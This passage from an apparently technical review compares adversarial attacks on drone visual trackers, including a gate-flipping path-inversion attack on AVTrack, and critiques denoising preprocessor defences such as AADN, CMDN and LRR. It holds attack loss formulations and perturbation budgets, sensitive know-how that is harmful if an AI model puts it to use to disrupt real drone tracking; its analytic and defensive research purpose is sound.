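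Jia and colleagues attack drone trackers with the 2021 TAP generator. An older method with the same abbreviation, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2018), also pushes features apart, but it computes perturbations iteratively and adds a term that keeps them smooth.

### How the attacks transfer between trackers

Jia and colleagues ran Ad2Attack, CSA and TAP on three Siamese trackers in their 2025 paper on a denoising preprocessor. The precision scores without the preprocessor are the best available comparison of the three attacks on drone video:

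| Tracker | Benchmark | Clean | Ad2Attack | CSA | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | UAVTrack112 | 0.815 | 0.515 | 0.403 | 0.543 |
| | UAV123 | 0.790 | 0.519 | 0.440 | 0.479 |
| | UAVDT | 0.821 | 0.579 | 0.452 | 0.503 |
| SiamMask | UAVTrack112 | 0.794 | 0.504 | 0.327 | 0.541 |
| | UAV123 | 0.790 | 0.577 | 0.445 | 0.538 |
| | UAVDT | 0.803 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.479 |
| SiamAPN | UAVTrack112 | 0.812 | 0.313 | 0.762 | 0.307 |
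| | UAV123 | 0.765 | 0.248 | 0.717 | 0.337 |
| | UAVDT | 0.708 | 0.291 | 0.680 | 0.231 |

The strongest attack depends on the tracker. CSA is the strongest against SiamRPN++ and SiamMask but barely affects SiamAPN. Ad2Attack and TAP reduce the performance of SiamRPN++ and SiamMask by about a third and that of SiamAPN by well over half.

CSA's failure on SiamAPN is a weakness of the attack, since the other two attacks hit that tracker hardest. Several differences between SiamAPN and SiamRPN++ could explain the failure. SiamAPN uses AlexNet, a much smaller backbone than the ResNet-50 in SiamRPN++ and SiamMask. It computes its own anchors, while CSA's losses assume preset ones. Its search region is 287 pixels wide instead of 255, so the generator's pattern reaches the network at a slightly different scale.

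The tests of UEN show how much the backbone matters by itself. Chen and colleagues trained generators against three trackers of the SiamRPN family with different backbones and tried each generator on all three. The table gives the relative loss of precision on OTB100:

| Generator trained against | AlexNet version | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet version | 96.7% | 22.6% | 35.3% |
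| MobileNet version | 58.5% | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-50 version | 37.0% | 25.5% | 88.5% |

Changing the backbone removed between a third and three quarters of the effect, even with a perturbation limit of 16 grey levels. The generator trained against MobileNet transferred best. An attacker who doesn't know which tracker the drone uses might therefore do better to train the generator against a small network than against the most accurate one, although three backbones are weak evidence for this.

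The original tests of CSA had already suggested weak transfer to other trackers. Yan and colleagues applied their generator to two versions of DaSiamRPN and to DiMP, a tracker that updates its model of the target while it runs. On LaSOT, these trackers lost 12% to 14% of their success score, while SiamRPN++ lost 64%. Yan and colleagues call this good transferability, but the retest on SiamAPN is a reason for more caution.

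The size of its perturbations is a plausible reason why Ad2Attack transfers so well. In the published example, CSA changes pixels by about 1 grey level on average. Ad2Attack rebuilds the whole crop with no per-pixel limit, and larger changes usually transfer better between networks. Jia and colleagues do not report the size of the changes for any of the attacks, so it is unclear from their results whether Ad2Attack transfers well because of its method or because its perturbations are larger.

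The retest also provides a check on the figures that Fu and colleagues published for Ad2Attack. Averaged over the three benchmarks, SiamRPN++'s precision under attack was close in the two papers, at 0.538 in the retest and 0.527 in the original. SiamMask's was slightly higher in the retest, at 0.534 instead of 0.495. SiamAPN's was lower, at 0.284 instead of 0.409, a gap about as wide as the one on UAVDT alone. SiamAPN's success score was also lower, at 0.123 instead of 0.173.

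A difference in the number of levels or in the handling of SiamAPN's larger crop could have this effect, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell. SiamRPN++ is the better reference for reproducing these attacks, because two teams' scores on it differ by about a point. On SiamAPN, any score between 0.28 and 0.41 would be consistent with the literature.

All the trackers in the retest are Siamese, so the results may not carry over to newer transformer trackers. Ad2Attack did much less damage to AVTrack, a transformer tracker, even after retraining.

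## Attacks on trackers that skip layers to save computation

Unlike the Siamese trackers, AVTrack has small modules that decide which layers to run for each frame. Liang and colleagues' path-inversion attack, published in August 2026, computes pixel changes that reverse those decisions.

### How a gate decides

AVTrack has 12 transformer blocks. Liang and colleagues count ten that it can skip, so the first two always run. Each of the ten has a gate, which works as follows, according to Wu and colleagues:

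1. The gate takes a thin slice of the tokens that come out of the previous block.
2. A single linear layer turns this slice into one number, the logit $l$.
3. The sigmoid function converts the logit into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-l})$.
4. If $p$ is above a threshold $\beta$, the block runs. Otherwise the tokens go on to the next block unchanged.

The developers set $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1. The training objective includes a penalty that keeps the average probability over all gates near a chosen value. Without this penalty, the network would learn to run every block, because a larger network fits its training data better.

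A module in LGTrack scores each of the last four blocks and chooses the one with the highest score, without using a threshold. Zhou and colleagues train the module to pick the block whose output is most similar to block 8's, a scheme they took from SGLATrack.

### The path-inversion attack

For the attack, Liang and colleagues trained a perturbation generator on LaSOT videos while keeping the tracker's weights fixed. The generator processes the search region in one branch and a learned noise pattern in another, then adds the outputs. An attention step selects the patches that matter most, which keep the full signal, while the others receive only the noise, at half strength. A decoder turns the result into an image-sized pattern, and a function limits every pixel change to 0.025 of the brightness range, about 6 grey levels. The attack leaves the template unchanged.

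The generator learns to reverse the gates by minimising the path loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{path} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_{t,k}\; l^{adv}_{t,k},$$

where $l^{adv}_{t,k}$ is the logit of gate $k$ in frame $t$ on the altered image, and $T = 9$ is the number of frames in a training segment. The sign $\eta_{t,k}$ is $+1$ if the block runs on the clean image and $-1$ if the tracker skips it. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the logits of open gates down and those of closed gates up.

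Three further losses support it. The response loss flattens the classification map so that no position stands out. The feature loss turns the search region's features away from the direction they have in the clean image, and the reconstruction loss keeps the image close to the original.

Anyone reimplementing the attack should check how the code sets $\eta$. The paper defines it as the sign of the clean logit, which changes at a probability of 0.5, but AVTrack's gates open only above $\beta$. If $\beta = 0.8$, a gate opens only above a logit of about 1.4. A gate with a clean logit of 1 is then closed, but its positive sign marks it as open, so training would push it further shut. Subtracting $\ln(\beta/(1-\beta))$ from the logit before taking the sign corrects this. Unlike the losses in CSA, the path loss has no floor, so training can keep pushing gates that have already flipped.

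### Does a hard threshold make the tracker fragile?

Liang and colleagues argue that layer skipping makes a tracker inherently unstable. Let $x$ be the features that reach a gate, $g(x)$ the gate's score and $\tau$ its threshold. The output is $f_{act}(x)$ if the block runs and $f_{skip}(x)$ if it does not. Now take a point $x_0$ exactly on the threshold and two points $x^+$ and $x^-$ at a tiny distance $\epsilon$ on either side of it. The block runs for one and not for the other, so

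$$\frac{\lVert f(x^+) - f(x^-)\rVert}{\lVert x^+ - x^-\rVert} \approx \frac{D}{2\epsilon} \to \infty, \qquad D = \lVert f_{act}(x_0) - f_{skip}(x_0)\rVert > 0.$$

The function has no finite Lipschitz constant at $x_0$, so no fixed factor limits how much a small change in the input can change the output.

This is correct, but it proves sensitivity only at the threshold. If a gate's score lies a margin $m$ above the threshold and changes by at most $G$ per unit of change in the features, an attacker has to move the features by at least $m/G$ to close the gate. A small perturbation cannot do this if the margin is large, however abrupt the jump would be. The jump $D$ may also be small, since skipping a block loses only that block's update.

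Trackers that don't skip layers can jump in the same way, because every tracker in this field reports the highest-scoring position, so its box jumps whenever two positions are almost tied. The proof therefore does not show that layer-skipping trackers are more fragile than others. Their relative fragility depends on whether an attacker with a realistic budget can push real video frames across the thresholds, and on how much harm a wrong route does.

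### How many gates flip

Liang and colleagues measured how often the attack reversed AVTrack's gates, with the blocks numbered from 0 to 11:

| Benchmark | Blocks 2–4 | Blocks 5–7 | Blocks 8–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTB70 | 4.3% | 62.4% | 89.3% |
| UAV123 | 4.7% | 65.0% | 92.7% |
| UAVDT | 4.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| VisDrone | 5.7% | 61.4% | 86.0% |

On DTB70 the change is abrupt at block 6, and more than 90% of frames had at least six reversed gates. Pixel changes of about 6 grey levels are therefore enough to push real inputs across most of the late thresholds, which the proof alone could not establish.

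The paper attributes the pattern to a cascade in which the perturbation is too weak to flip the early gates but grows from block to block, and each flipped gate distorts the features that the next gate receives. This is plausible, but the late gates may also have been closer to their thresholds on clean video and so flipped more easily without any cascade. Logging how far each gate is from its threshold on clean video would help to separate the two explanations.

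Anyone repeating the measurement should also record how many gates flip under random noise and between neighbouring clean frames. The clean and attacked decisions should come from the same crop, because once the tracker has drifted, its search region shows a different place, where a gate may flip without any perturbation.

Liang and colleagues found that the share of flipped gates correlated most strongly with the overlap two frames later, at −0.11, and took this as a sign that flips come before tracking failures. A correlation that weak accounts for only about 1% of the variation in overlap. However, the late gates flip in almost every frame, so the share of flipped gates had little room to vary.

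### Swapping the routes

The best evidence that the flipped gates cause the damage comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues separated the pixels from the route. They ran AVTrack on clean or attacked images and forced it to use either the route it takes on clean images or the one it takes under attack. On DTB70, the success scores were:

| | Clean route | Attacked route |
|---|---|---|
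| Clean images | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| Attacked images | 50.4% | 8.2% |

The recovery ratio is the share of the damage that disappears when the attacked images go through the clean route:

$$\frac{50.4 - 8.2}{65.0 - 8.2} = \frac{42.2}{56.8} \approx 74\%.$$

The injection ratio is the share of the damage that the attacked route causes on clean images:

$$\frac{65.0 - 37.0}{65.0 - 8.2} = \frac{28.0}{56.8} \approx 49\%.$$

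Over six benchmarks, the recovery ratio averages 81.5% and the injection ratio 40.8%. Most of the damage therefore needs the wrong route, but only about 41% comes from the route alone. Another 41% occurs only when the wrong route and the attacked pixels are combined, and 18% comes from the pixels alone. On DTB70, the attacked route alone lowers the score by 28.0 points and the attacked pixels alone lower it by 14.6. Together they lower it by 56.8, which is 14.2 more than the sum. Liang and colleagues conclude that the "overwhelming majority" of the damage comes from the change of route. The recovery ratio seems to support this, but the injection ratio is only half as large.

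Restoring the clean route requires the clean image, which a drone under attack does not have, so the experiment does not test a defence. The perturbation was also computed to flip gates, so, as expected, it does less harm once the gates can't flip. An attacker who knew that the route was fixed would train the generator with a different objective. A useful control would force random wrong routes on clean images. If these did as much harm as the attacked route, AVTrack would be fragile to any unusual route, and the attacker would not need to find a particularly bad one.

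### Ablations that disagree

Liang and colleagues also removed each loss from the training or cut its weight. The two sets of results do not fit together. These are the success scores on DTB70, where a lower score means a stronger attack:

| Loss | Removed | Weight cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Path loss | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Response loss | 16.6% | 14.6% |
| Feature loss | 9.8% | 26.1% |
| Reconstruction loss | 13.8% | 22.7% |

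The complete attack scores 8.2% in the runs that remove a loss and 10.1% in those that reduce a weight. The latter probably started from a path weight of 1 instead of the paper's stated 2, which might explain the small gap.

The effect of the path loss is unclear. Without it, the attack still works about as well as several ordinary attacks, but with the path loss at a tenth of its full weight, the attack has no effect. The tracker's success score is then 65.6%, compared with 65.0% on clean input and 61.8% under random noise. The pattern is similar on UAVDT, where success is 31.5% without the path loss, 55.2% with the reduced weight and 52.9% under random noise. Reducing the weight should give a result between those for no path loss and the full path loss. The generator in that run probably produced almost no perturbation, either because training failed or because the run differed from the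 others in a way the paper does not mention.

The feature and reconstruction losses show the same pattern on a smaller scale: reducing their weight weakened the attack more than removing them did. Removing the reconstruction loss should also, if anything, strengthen the attack, because that loss only restrains it. These results suggest that the outcome varies a good deal between training runs. The ablations are consistent with the path loss being the most important, but they are weak evidence of how much it contributes. A tester who retrains the generator should do so several times with different random seeds, and log the perturbation size and the share of flipped gates for each run.

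### All attacks on AVTrack compared

Liang and colleagues compared their attack with eight others. Besides the attacks from the preceding sections, they included UAP, which adds one fixed pattern to every image; TTAttack, a later generator by the researchers who built TAP; and ICAttack, originally designed for trackers that combine a colour camera with a thermal one. DFA weakens the tracker's features.

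| Attack | Budget | DTB70 precision / success (%) | UAVDT precision / success (%) | Attack and tracker (frames/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3 / 65.0 | 82.1 / 58.7 | 79.5 |
| Random noise | – | 82.3 / 61.8 | 76.3 / 52.9 | – |
| DFA | 3.1% | 72.3 / 55.1 | 71.9 / 49.0 | 13.7 |
| Ad2Attack | 3.1% | 71.9 / 48.4 | 67.2 / 41.8 | 49.7 |
| CSA | 3.1% | 71.2 / 47.6 | 62.8 / 35.5 | 17.0 |
| TTAttack | 3.1% | 54.0 / 35.9 | 45.6 / 23.6 | 29.7 |
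| FGSM | 3.1% | 53.3 / 34.7 | 56.3 / 41.5 | 11.2 |
| UAP | 3.1% | 48.2 / 35.8 | 31.0 / 20.3 | 11.4 |
| ICAttack | 2.5% | 38.0 / 30.3 | 20.8 / 15.1 | 22.8 |
| RTAA | 3.1% | 19.0 / 12.4 | 25.3 / 16.8 | 4.6 |
| Path inversion | 2.5% | 16.1 / 8.2 | 18.2 / 8.5 | 62.5 |

Path inversion did the most damage on all six benchmarks, but on DTB70 precision under RTAA was within 3 points of precision under path inversion, and the same was true of ICAttack on UAVDT. The gap was much wider on UAV123, where precision was 11.6% under path inversion, 27.3% under RTAA and 38.9% under ICAttack. UAP lowered precision on UAVDT to 31.0% with one fixed pattern that needs no computation during the flight.

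The accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the speeds. UAP only adds a stored pattern, yet it runs at 11.4 frames per second here, whereas SiamRPN++ lost barely one frame per second when Jia, Ma and colleagues added a fixed pattern to its input. CSA adds about 46 milliseconds to the tracker's own time, but Yan and colleagues measured less than 9 milliseconds for its generator. These differences probably come more from the implementations and the machine used than from the attacks.

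None of the speeds were measured on a drone's computer. The paper lists four RTX 4090 cards for training, but no machine for the timings. AVTrack slows from 79.5 to 42.3 frames per second on a Jetson AGX Xavier. If the generator slowed by the same factor, its 3.4 milliseconds would become about 6.4, and the attack and tracker together would take 30 milliseconds per frame, just fast enough for a camera at 30 frames per second. This estimate could be far too optimistic, because AVTrack ran at 256.8 frames per second on the older TitanX card used by Wu and colleagues. The 79.5 figure therefore probably includes other work, such as loading images, that would slow down by a different factor.

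Flipping gates also changes how much the tracker computes. AVTrack normally runs more than half its blocks, so reversing most of the late gates may switch off more blocks than it switches on. The tracker would then run faster under attack, and the generator would take longer than the 3.4 milliseconds.

### Why LGTrack loses less

Liang and colleagues trained the attack separately against SGLATrack and LGTrack. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the scores were:

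| Tracker | Precision, clean → attacked | Success, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| AVTrack | 83.5% → 15.9% | 64.5% → 8.6% |
| SGLATrack | 83.0% → 18.0% | 64.5% → 14.3% |
| LGTrack | 83.1% → 44.0% | 64.1% → 34.7% |

They give two reasons for LGTrack's smaller loss. It is a stronger tracker to begin with, and its routing choice covers only three blocks, compared with ten in AVTrack. The clean scores do not support the first reason, because the three trackers score within half a point of each other. The second makes sense, since more of LGTrack's computation is fixed in advance, although Zhou and colleagues describe a choice among four blocks.

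This explanation doesn't easily account for SGLATrack, which also runs just one block from a group of late ones but lost almost as much as AVTrack. Perhaps fewer of its early blocks are fixed. LGTrack also differs in its training, which blanks out parts of the template, and in an extra attention module between the transformer and the output layers. Either difference could make it more robust, and training LGTrack without them would test this.

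The attack also reduced LGTrack's success score on DTB70 to 37.6%, close to the 35.9% it left AVTrack with when the attack was trained without the path loss. Much of the damage to LGTrack may therefore come from the other losses. The route-swapping experiment would show whether this is so, but Liang and colleagues report it only for AVTrack.

The attack is also weaker without the target tracker's weights. A generator trained against one of the three trackers did less damage to the other two, by an amount that varied from pair to pair. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the gates, because each tracker has its own thresholds and modules.

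### Attacks that raise the computing cost

Attacks on networks that adapt their computation to the input go back to at least 2020, but the earlier ones usually tried to make the network slow. DeepSloth, introduced in *A Panda?* (2020), attacks classifiers with several exits, which stop early when they are confident of the answer. Its perturbations prevent this and can cancel all the savings in computation. SlowFormer, by Navaneet and colleagues, targets vision transformers that discard unimportant tokens. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) explains that SlowFormer uses a single visible patch, computed once for all images, to make the network keep as many tokens as possible. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) reports success rates of 100%, 60% and 40% for this attack on three such transformers.

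Liang and colleagues tried to transfer DeepSloth and SlowFormer to AVTrack. DeepSloth did not fit because its objective needs intermediate exits, which AVTrack doesn't have. SlowFormer lowered AVTrack's precision on UAVDT from 82.1% to 78.0%, a smaller drop than random noise caused. However, SlowFormer was not designed to reduce accuracy, and the comparison does not include the tracker's computing cost.

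AVTrack normally runs more than half of its blocks, so an attack that forces it to run all of them could at most double its time per frame on the Jetson, to about 47 milliseconds. On a drone with a camera at 30 frames per second, the tracker might then start to miss frames. LGTrack always runs the same number of blocks, which rules out this kind of attack.

### Remedies for the gates

Liang and colleagues propose three defences: making the gates' decisions partly random, replacing the hard threshold with a soft one, and training the tracker on attacked inputs with a penalty that takes the routes into account. The paper refers readers to its supplementary material for defence strategies, but the appendix tests none of the three and contains only further measurements of the attack.

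Random gates would make the route harder to predict, but they would also lower accuracy somewhat, because a wrong route does harm even on clean video. Running clean images through the attacked route lowered success by 23 points on average, though random routes might do less damage. If each gate opened with its own probability $p$, an attack that pushed $p$ close to the wrong extreme would still make the gate open or close wrongly nearly every time. An attacker who knew about the randomness could also train the generator over many random routes. *MOAT* (2026) also proposes random transformations, for vision transformers, but to defend against attacks that increase computation.

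A soft threshold mixes the two outputs in proportion to the gate's score:

$$f(x) = f_{skip}(x) + \sigma\big(k\,(g(x)-\tau)\big)\,\big(f_{act}(x) - f_{skip}(x)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $k$ sets how steep the transition is. This removes the jump, since the mixing weight now changes by at most $k/4$ per unit of the gate's score. However, a steep transition would still let small perturbations do a lot of damage. The tracker also has to run a block before it can mix in the result, so it no longer saves computation by skipping.

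Training on attacked routes looks more promising, because it would teach the late blocks to cope with features that arrive by an unusual path. But *A Panda?* found adversarial training ineffective against DeepSloth, though for a different kind of network and a different aim.

A simpler option is to remove the gates. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of AVTrack with six blocks, half the usual number. It appears to run all six on every frame, because they list a single amount of computation for it instead of a range. Its mean precision over five benchmarks was 83.6%, compared with 84.1% for AVTrack, and it ran faster on the Jetson, at 46.1 frames per second instead of 42.3. If its route is fixed, path inversion has no gate decisions to flip, though attacks on the outputs or the features could still work. Testing both versions against RTAA and a generator trained without the path loss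 would show how much robustness the fixed route adds.

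## How denoising preprocessors are built and trained

A denoising preprocessor rebuilds each image crop before the tracker receives it. It leaves the tracker unchanged, and the same preprocessor can in principle serve several trackers. Removing or softening the gates, by contrast, would require retraining the tracker and would protect one kind of tracker against one kind of attack. The preprocessor normally runs on every frame because the operator cannot know when an attack begins.

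### Template, search region or both

The search region changes with every frame, so a preprocessor for it has to run on every frame. The template needs cleaning only once, at the start of the video, which adds almost no computation. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, train separate networks for the search region and the template, and the user can install either or both. Because one network cleans the template, their design, AADN, can also act against the one-shot attacks on it.

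A preprocessor alters images slightly even when there is no attack, so if it cleans only the search region, the tracker compares a processed crop with an unprocessed template. When Wu, Yu and colleagues did this on clean LaSOT videos, the success score of SiamRPN++ fell from 49.6% to 43.2%. When they processed both crops, it fell only to 45.5%. They suggest that two processed crops match each other better. On OTB100 the difference almost vanished (64.0% and 64.4%), so processing both crops is not always clearly better, and both arrangements are worth testing.

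### Why the tracker takes part in the training

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to show it perturbed images and penalise every difference between its output and the clean originals. For a tracker this is a poor objective. Let $s$ be the clean search region and $r = s + e$ the rebuilt one, so that $e$ is the error the preprocessor leaves behind. For small errors, the tracker's output changes by about

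$$F(z, r) - F(z, s) \approx J e,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each input pixel. A loss on the pixels penalises the size of $e$, but whether the tracker loses its target depends on the size of $Je$. The two can differ enormously. CSA changes pixels by about one grey level on average and roughly halves the precision of SiamRPN++ on OTB100. Brightening the whole image by one grey level is an error of similar size, and it should hardly affect the tracker. Judged by its pixels, the attacked image is already nearly perfect.

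The published designs therefore include the tracker in the training. One training step in the 2025 design by Jia and colleagues goes like this:

1. An attack alters a clean search region.
2. The preprocessor rebuilds it.
3. The tracker processes the clean and the rebuilt version.
4. The training program compares the two sets of features and output maps, as well as the pixels.
5. It passes the gradient of the combined error back through the tracker to the preprocessor and adjusts only the preprocessor's weights.

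The tracker's weights stay fixed, or frozen, throughout. This takes less computation than retraining the tracker on attacked images, and it avoids the loss of accuracy on clean video that such retraining often causes. The drawback is that the preprocessor learns what matters to one particular tracker. Every preprocessor described below that has a published training procedure was trained using SiamRPN++, and whether they help other trackers has to be tested.

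### AADN: new attacks in every training step

AADN uses U-Nets, the same type of network that generates CSA's perturbations. Shortcuts in a U-Net carry fine detail from its early stages to its late ones, which keeps the rebuilt image sharp but can also let a faint perturbation through, so the network must learn in training what to block.

Wu, Yu and colleagues compare the tracker's output with the true box, using the loss that developers use to train trackers:

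$$L_{Dua} = L_{cls} + L_{reg}.$$

Here $L_{cls}$ measures errors in the classification map and $L_{reg}$ measures errors in the position and size of the box. Training adjusts the preprocessor to lower this loss on images that have been altered to raise it. Each batch takes two passes. The first runs on the search region with random noise of up to 2.5 grey levels added. The program then calculates how each pixel affects the loss and shifts every pixel by another 2.5 levels in the direction that increases the loss. The second pass runs on this attacked image, and the program uses the resulting loss to update the preprocessor.

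The gradient in the first pass runs through the preprocessor as well as the tracker. AADN therefore trains against a simple defence-aware attack, recomputed for every batch, which is the main strength of its design. However, the attack is weak. It takes a single step, and the noise and step together can change a pixel by at most 5 grey levels, while most published attacks allow up to 8. The paper also states the limit as a bound on the total size of the perturbation, which does not match the per-pixel step in its algorithm. Anyone reimplementing AADN should follow the algorithm.

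A preprocessor trained with true boxes as labels may learn to make the target more conspicuous than it was in the clean image, which would correct some of the tracker's own mistakes. But nothing in the loss requires the output to resemble the clean image, which may be one reason AADN lowers the tracker's accuracy on clean video.

Wu, Yu and colleagues trained the search-region network with the classification half of the loss, the regression half, or both, and tested each version against CSA on OTB100. Precision was 49.1% without a defence, 74.7% with classification alone, 74.3% with regression alone and 76.6% with both. Either half alone gave most of the improvement, perhaps because any training attack computed from one output map also disturbs the features used to compute the other.

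### The U-Nets of Jia and colleagues

Jia, Li and Yuan (2024) built a U-Net for drone trackers in *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, and all three reused it in the 2025 paper with different losses. Both versions take the search region at 512 × 512 pixels and halve its width and height eight times, down to 2 × 2 cells, before enlarging it again. Jia, Li and Yuan chose 512 because trackers use different crop sizes, including 255 pixels for SiamRPN++, 287 for SiamAPN and up to 831 in long-term tracking. Interpolation resizes each crop to 512 pixels and then back to the tracker's own size.

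The network's input resolution is higher than small targets need. The search region around a 15-pixel car contains about 60 × 60 camera pixels, so the network processes about 73 input pixels for each camera pixel.

#### The losses of 2025

Unlike AADN, the 2025 network learns to reproduce the tracker's output on the clean image, including any mistakes. The loss has four parts. In the formulas, the superscript *ori* marks the clean search region and *rec* the rebuilt one, $N$ is the batch size, $P_t$ and $P_b$ are the tracker's probabilities for target and background, and $T$ and $B$ are the target and background positions in the clean image.

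The score loss compares the classification maps:

$$L_{score} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\big|P_t^{rec}[T] - P_t^{ori}[T]\big| + \big|P_b^{rec}[B] - P_b^{ori}[B]\big|\Big).$$

The drift loss compares the regression maps at the target's position:

$$L_{drift} = \frac{10}{N}\sum_{T}\Big\{\big|R_w^{rec}R_h^{rec} - R_w^{ori}R_h^{ori}\big| + \big(R_x^{rec} - R_x^{ori}\big)^2 + \big(R_y^{rec} - R_y^{ori}\big)^2\Big\}.$$

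These two make up the decision loss. The feature loss adds up the distances between the feature maps $FM_i$ of the two images over $k$ layers of the backbone, and the pixel loss measures the distance between the images themselves:

$$L_f = \frac{500}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert FM_i^{ori} - FM_i^{rec}\big\rVert, \qquad L_2 = \frac{700}{N}\big\lVert I^{ori} - I^{rec}\big\rVert.$$

The score loss reuses the Ad2Attack paper's mistaken definition of the background area, which, taken literally, makes the background half of the loss always zero.

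The drift loss can also miss errors in box size, because its size term compares the product of $R_w$ and $R_h$. In trackers of the SiamRPN family, these are logarithms, so their product is not the area of the box. Suppose the clean image gives 0.5 and 0.2, a box 165% as wide and 122% as high as the anchor, and the rebuilt image gives −0.5 and −0.2, a box 61% as wide and 82% as high. The second box has about a quarter of the area of the first, but both products are 0.1, so the size term is zero. An attack that drives both outputs to −5, as CSA tries to, still produces a large loss, so the problem is with moderate errors, which the feature and pixel losses may still correct. Comparing $R_w$ and $R_h$ separately would fix it.

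#### Does each loss matter?

Jia and colleagues trained the network with different weights and tested it on 180 videos they had held back from GOT-10k. The weights are in the order score, drift, feature, pixel:

| Losses | Weights | Precision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, chosen weights | 1, 10, 500, 700 | 0.617 | 0.497 |
| All, slightly different weights | 5, 15, 550, 750 | 0.609 | 0.472 |
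| All, slightly different weights | 3, 12, 450, 650 | 0.598 | 0.470 |
| All, unweighted | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.518 | 0.324 |
| Decision losses only | 1, 10, 0, 0 | 0.532 | 0.358 |
| Feature loss only | 0, 0, 500, 0 | 0.552 | 0.410 |
| Pixel loss only | 0, 0, 0, 700 | 0.520 | 0.344 |

Each loss does worse alone than in combination, and the pixel loss alone does worst, as expected from the argument about $Je$. The raw losses differ greatly in magnitude, and the weights bring them into a similar range. Their exact values matter little as long as they do this, but without weighting, most of the benefit disappears.

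The paper also measured whether the losses push the network's weights in the same direction during training. The pixel loss aligned little with the decision losses, while the feature loss aligned moderately with all the others. The features may therefore be the best single guide to what a tracker needs.

No run leaves out just one loss, so the table does not show whether the decision losses still help once the feature and pixel losses are in place. This matters for transformer trackers, because the decision losses would need a new design for those that predict the corners of the box. If the feature and pixel losses did nearly as well alone, the same training method would suit almost any tracker. AVTrack is an easier case because the decision losses could compare its score, offset and size maps.

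#### What changed between the two versions

Jia, Li and Yuan used the same score, drift and pixel losses in 2024, with different weights. They replaced the feature loss with a similarity loss that compared the structure of feature maps, to reduce false alarms in an attack detector that ran alongside the preprocessor. They trained on images from Ad2Attack and from a stronger variant of it that they built. The 2025 network was trained on Ad2Attack, CSA and TAP, so its training included a feature-level attack.

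Both training sets contain only attacked images, on the assumption that a network which learns to output clean images will leave clean ones unchanged. The 2025 tests support this, as the three trackers kept at least 95% of their precision on clean drone video.

Jia and colleagues say they retrained the 2024 design on the 2025 training set to isolate the effect of the new losses, but some of the figures make this doubtful. For SiamRPN++ under Ad2Attack, the 2025 paper reports six scores for the older network that match the 2024 paper to the third decimal, which a retrained network would be very unlikely to reproduce. If those scores come from the original network, the others may too, and the newer network's advantage against TAP could come from training on TAP rather than from the feature loss.

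### CMDN: hiding half the image

*CMDN* takes a different approach that needs no attacked images for training. It builds on the masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns about images by filling in patches that the training program has hidden. The developers began with such a network, already trained on ordinary pictures, and adapted it to rebuild search regions:

1. The program resizes the search region to 224 × 224 pixels and the template to 112 × 112, and cuts both into patches of 16 × 16.
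2. It hides a random half of the search region's 196 patches. It also makes a second copy in which the other half is hidden.
3. The network encodes the visible patches of each copy together with the template.
4. A decoder fills in the hidden patches of both copies.
5. The program assembles the rebuilt patches into a complete image.

Every patch in the output is therefore newly generated. An ordinary masked autoencoder would leave the visible half unchanged, along with any perturbation in it. The network still predicts the hidden patches from visible ones that carry the perturbation, so the method relies on the perturbation losing its effect during prediction.

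At these sizes, a square target is about 56 pixels wide in both crops, whatever its size in the camera frame, and covers roughly 12 patches of the search region. About six of those patches are available to the network in each copy. The template shows the target at the same scale, so the network can use it to help fill in the missing patches. This should work less well when the target has turned and no longer resembles its template.

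The training loss has a pixel part and a feature part, computed with the frozen backbone of SiamRPN++, and no decision losses. The training data are 100,000 template and search pairs from general image collections. In an ablation against CSA, the new loss alone improved on the plain masked autoencoder. Rebuilding both halves without that loss made the defence worse than the plain version, according to the paper because it lost visual detail that the tracker needs. Using the new loss with the rebuilt halves worked best, but weighting the loss too far towards pixels or features weakened the defence.

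Three details of the design matter in practice:

- The masks are random, so the same image produces a slightly different result each time. The paper averages five runs, and a tester should do something similar.
- The paper speaks of encoding the template and both halves "jointly". If the two halves could exchange information inside the encoder, the network would have access to the patches it is supposed to predict, so a reimplementation should process them in separate passes.
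- To clean the template, CMDN uses the template as its own guide. If an attacker has altered it, the guide carries the perturbation too. Using the cleaned template to rebuild the later search regions would at least limit the damage.

### LRR: earlier frames and a description in words

LRR, also from 2024, is the only one of these preprocessors that uses several consecutive frames. According to Jia and colleagues, it turns them into an implicit representation of the video, a function that returns image content for any position and time. A second network then resamples the current frame from this representation. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, as a guide so that the rebuilt frame stays consistent with the kind of object the tracker is following.

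Several frames give several views of the same scene, so a perturbation that changes from frame to frame is easier to tell apart from the scene than one in a single picture. An attacker can weaken this advantage by carrying the perturbation forward, as SPARK does, or by using one fixed pattern. In tests by Jia and colleagues, LRR still did very well against SPARK, but it did poorly against TAP, which attacks the features. Guidance from text is useful because a word such as "car" does not change when someone alters the pixels. *CMDN* describes LRR as too slow for drones, at about 29 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card.

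### The single-frame designs compared

The four networks that work on one frame at a time differ mainly in what they practised on:

| Network | Input size (pixels) | Attacked images in training | Uses the template to rebuild the search region | Trackers tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADN | 256 (search region), 128 (template) | One-step attack, recomputed through the preprocessor | No | SiamRPN++, SiamRPN, SiamMask, OCEAN |
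| CMDN | 224 (search region), 112 (template) | None | Yes | SiamRPN++, SiamAPN, HiFT, Aba-ViTrack |
| Jia, Li and Yuan, 2024 | 512 | Ad2Attack and a variant | No | SiamRPN++, later SiamAPN and SiamMask |
| Jia and colleagues, 2025 | 512 | Ad2Attack, CSA, TAP | No | SiamRPN++, SiamAPN, SiamMask |

(AADN's sizes follow from the names of its two networks, UNet-128 and UNet-256. OCEAN is a tracker without anchors, and Aba-ViTrack is a transformer tracker for drones.)

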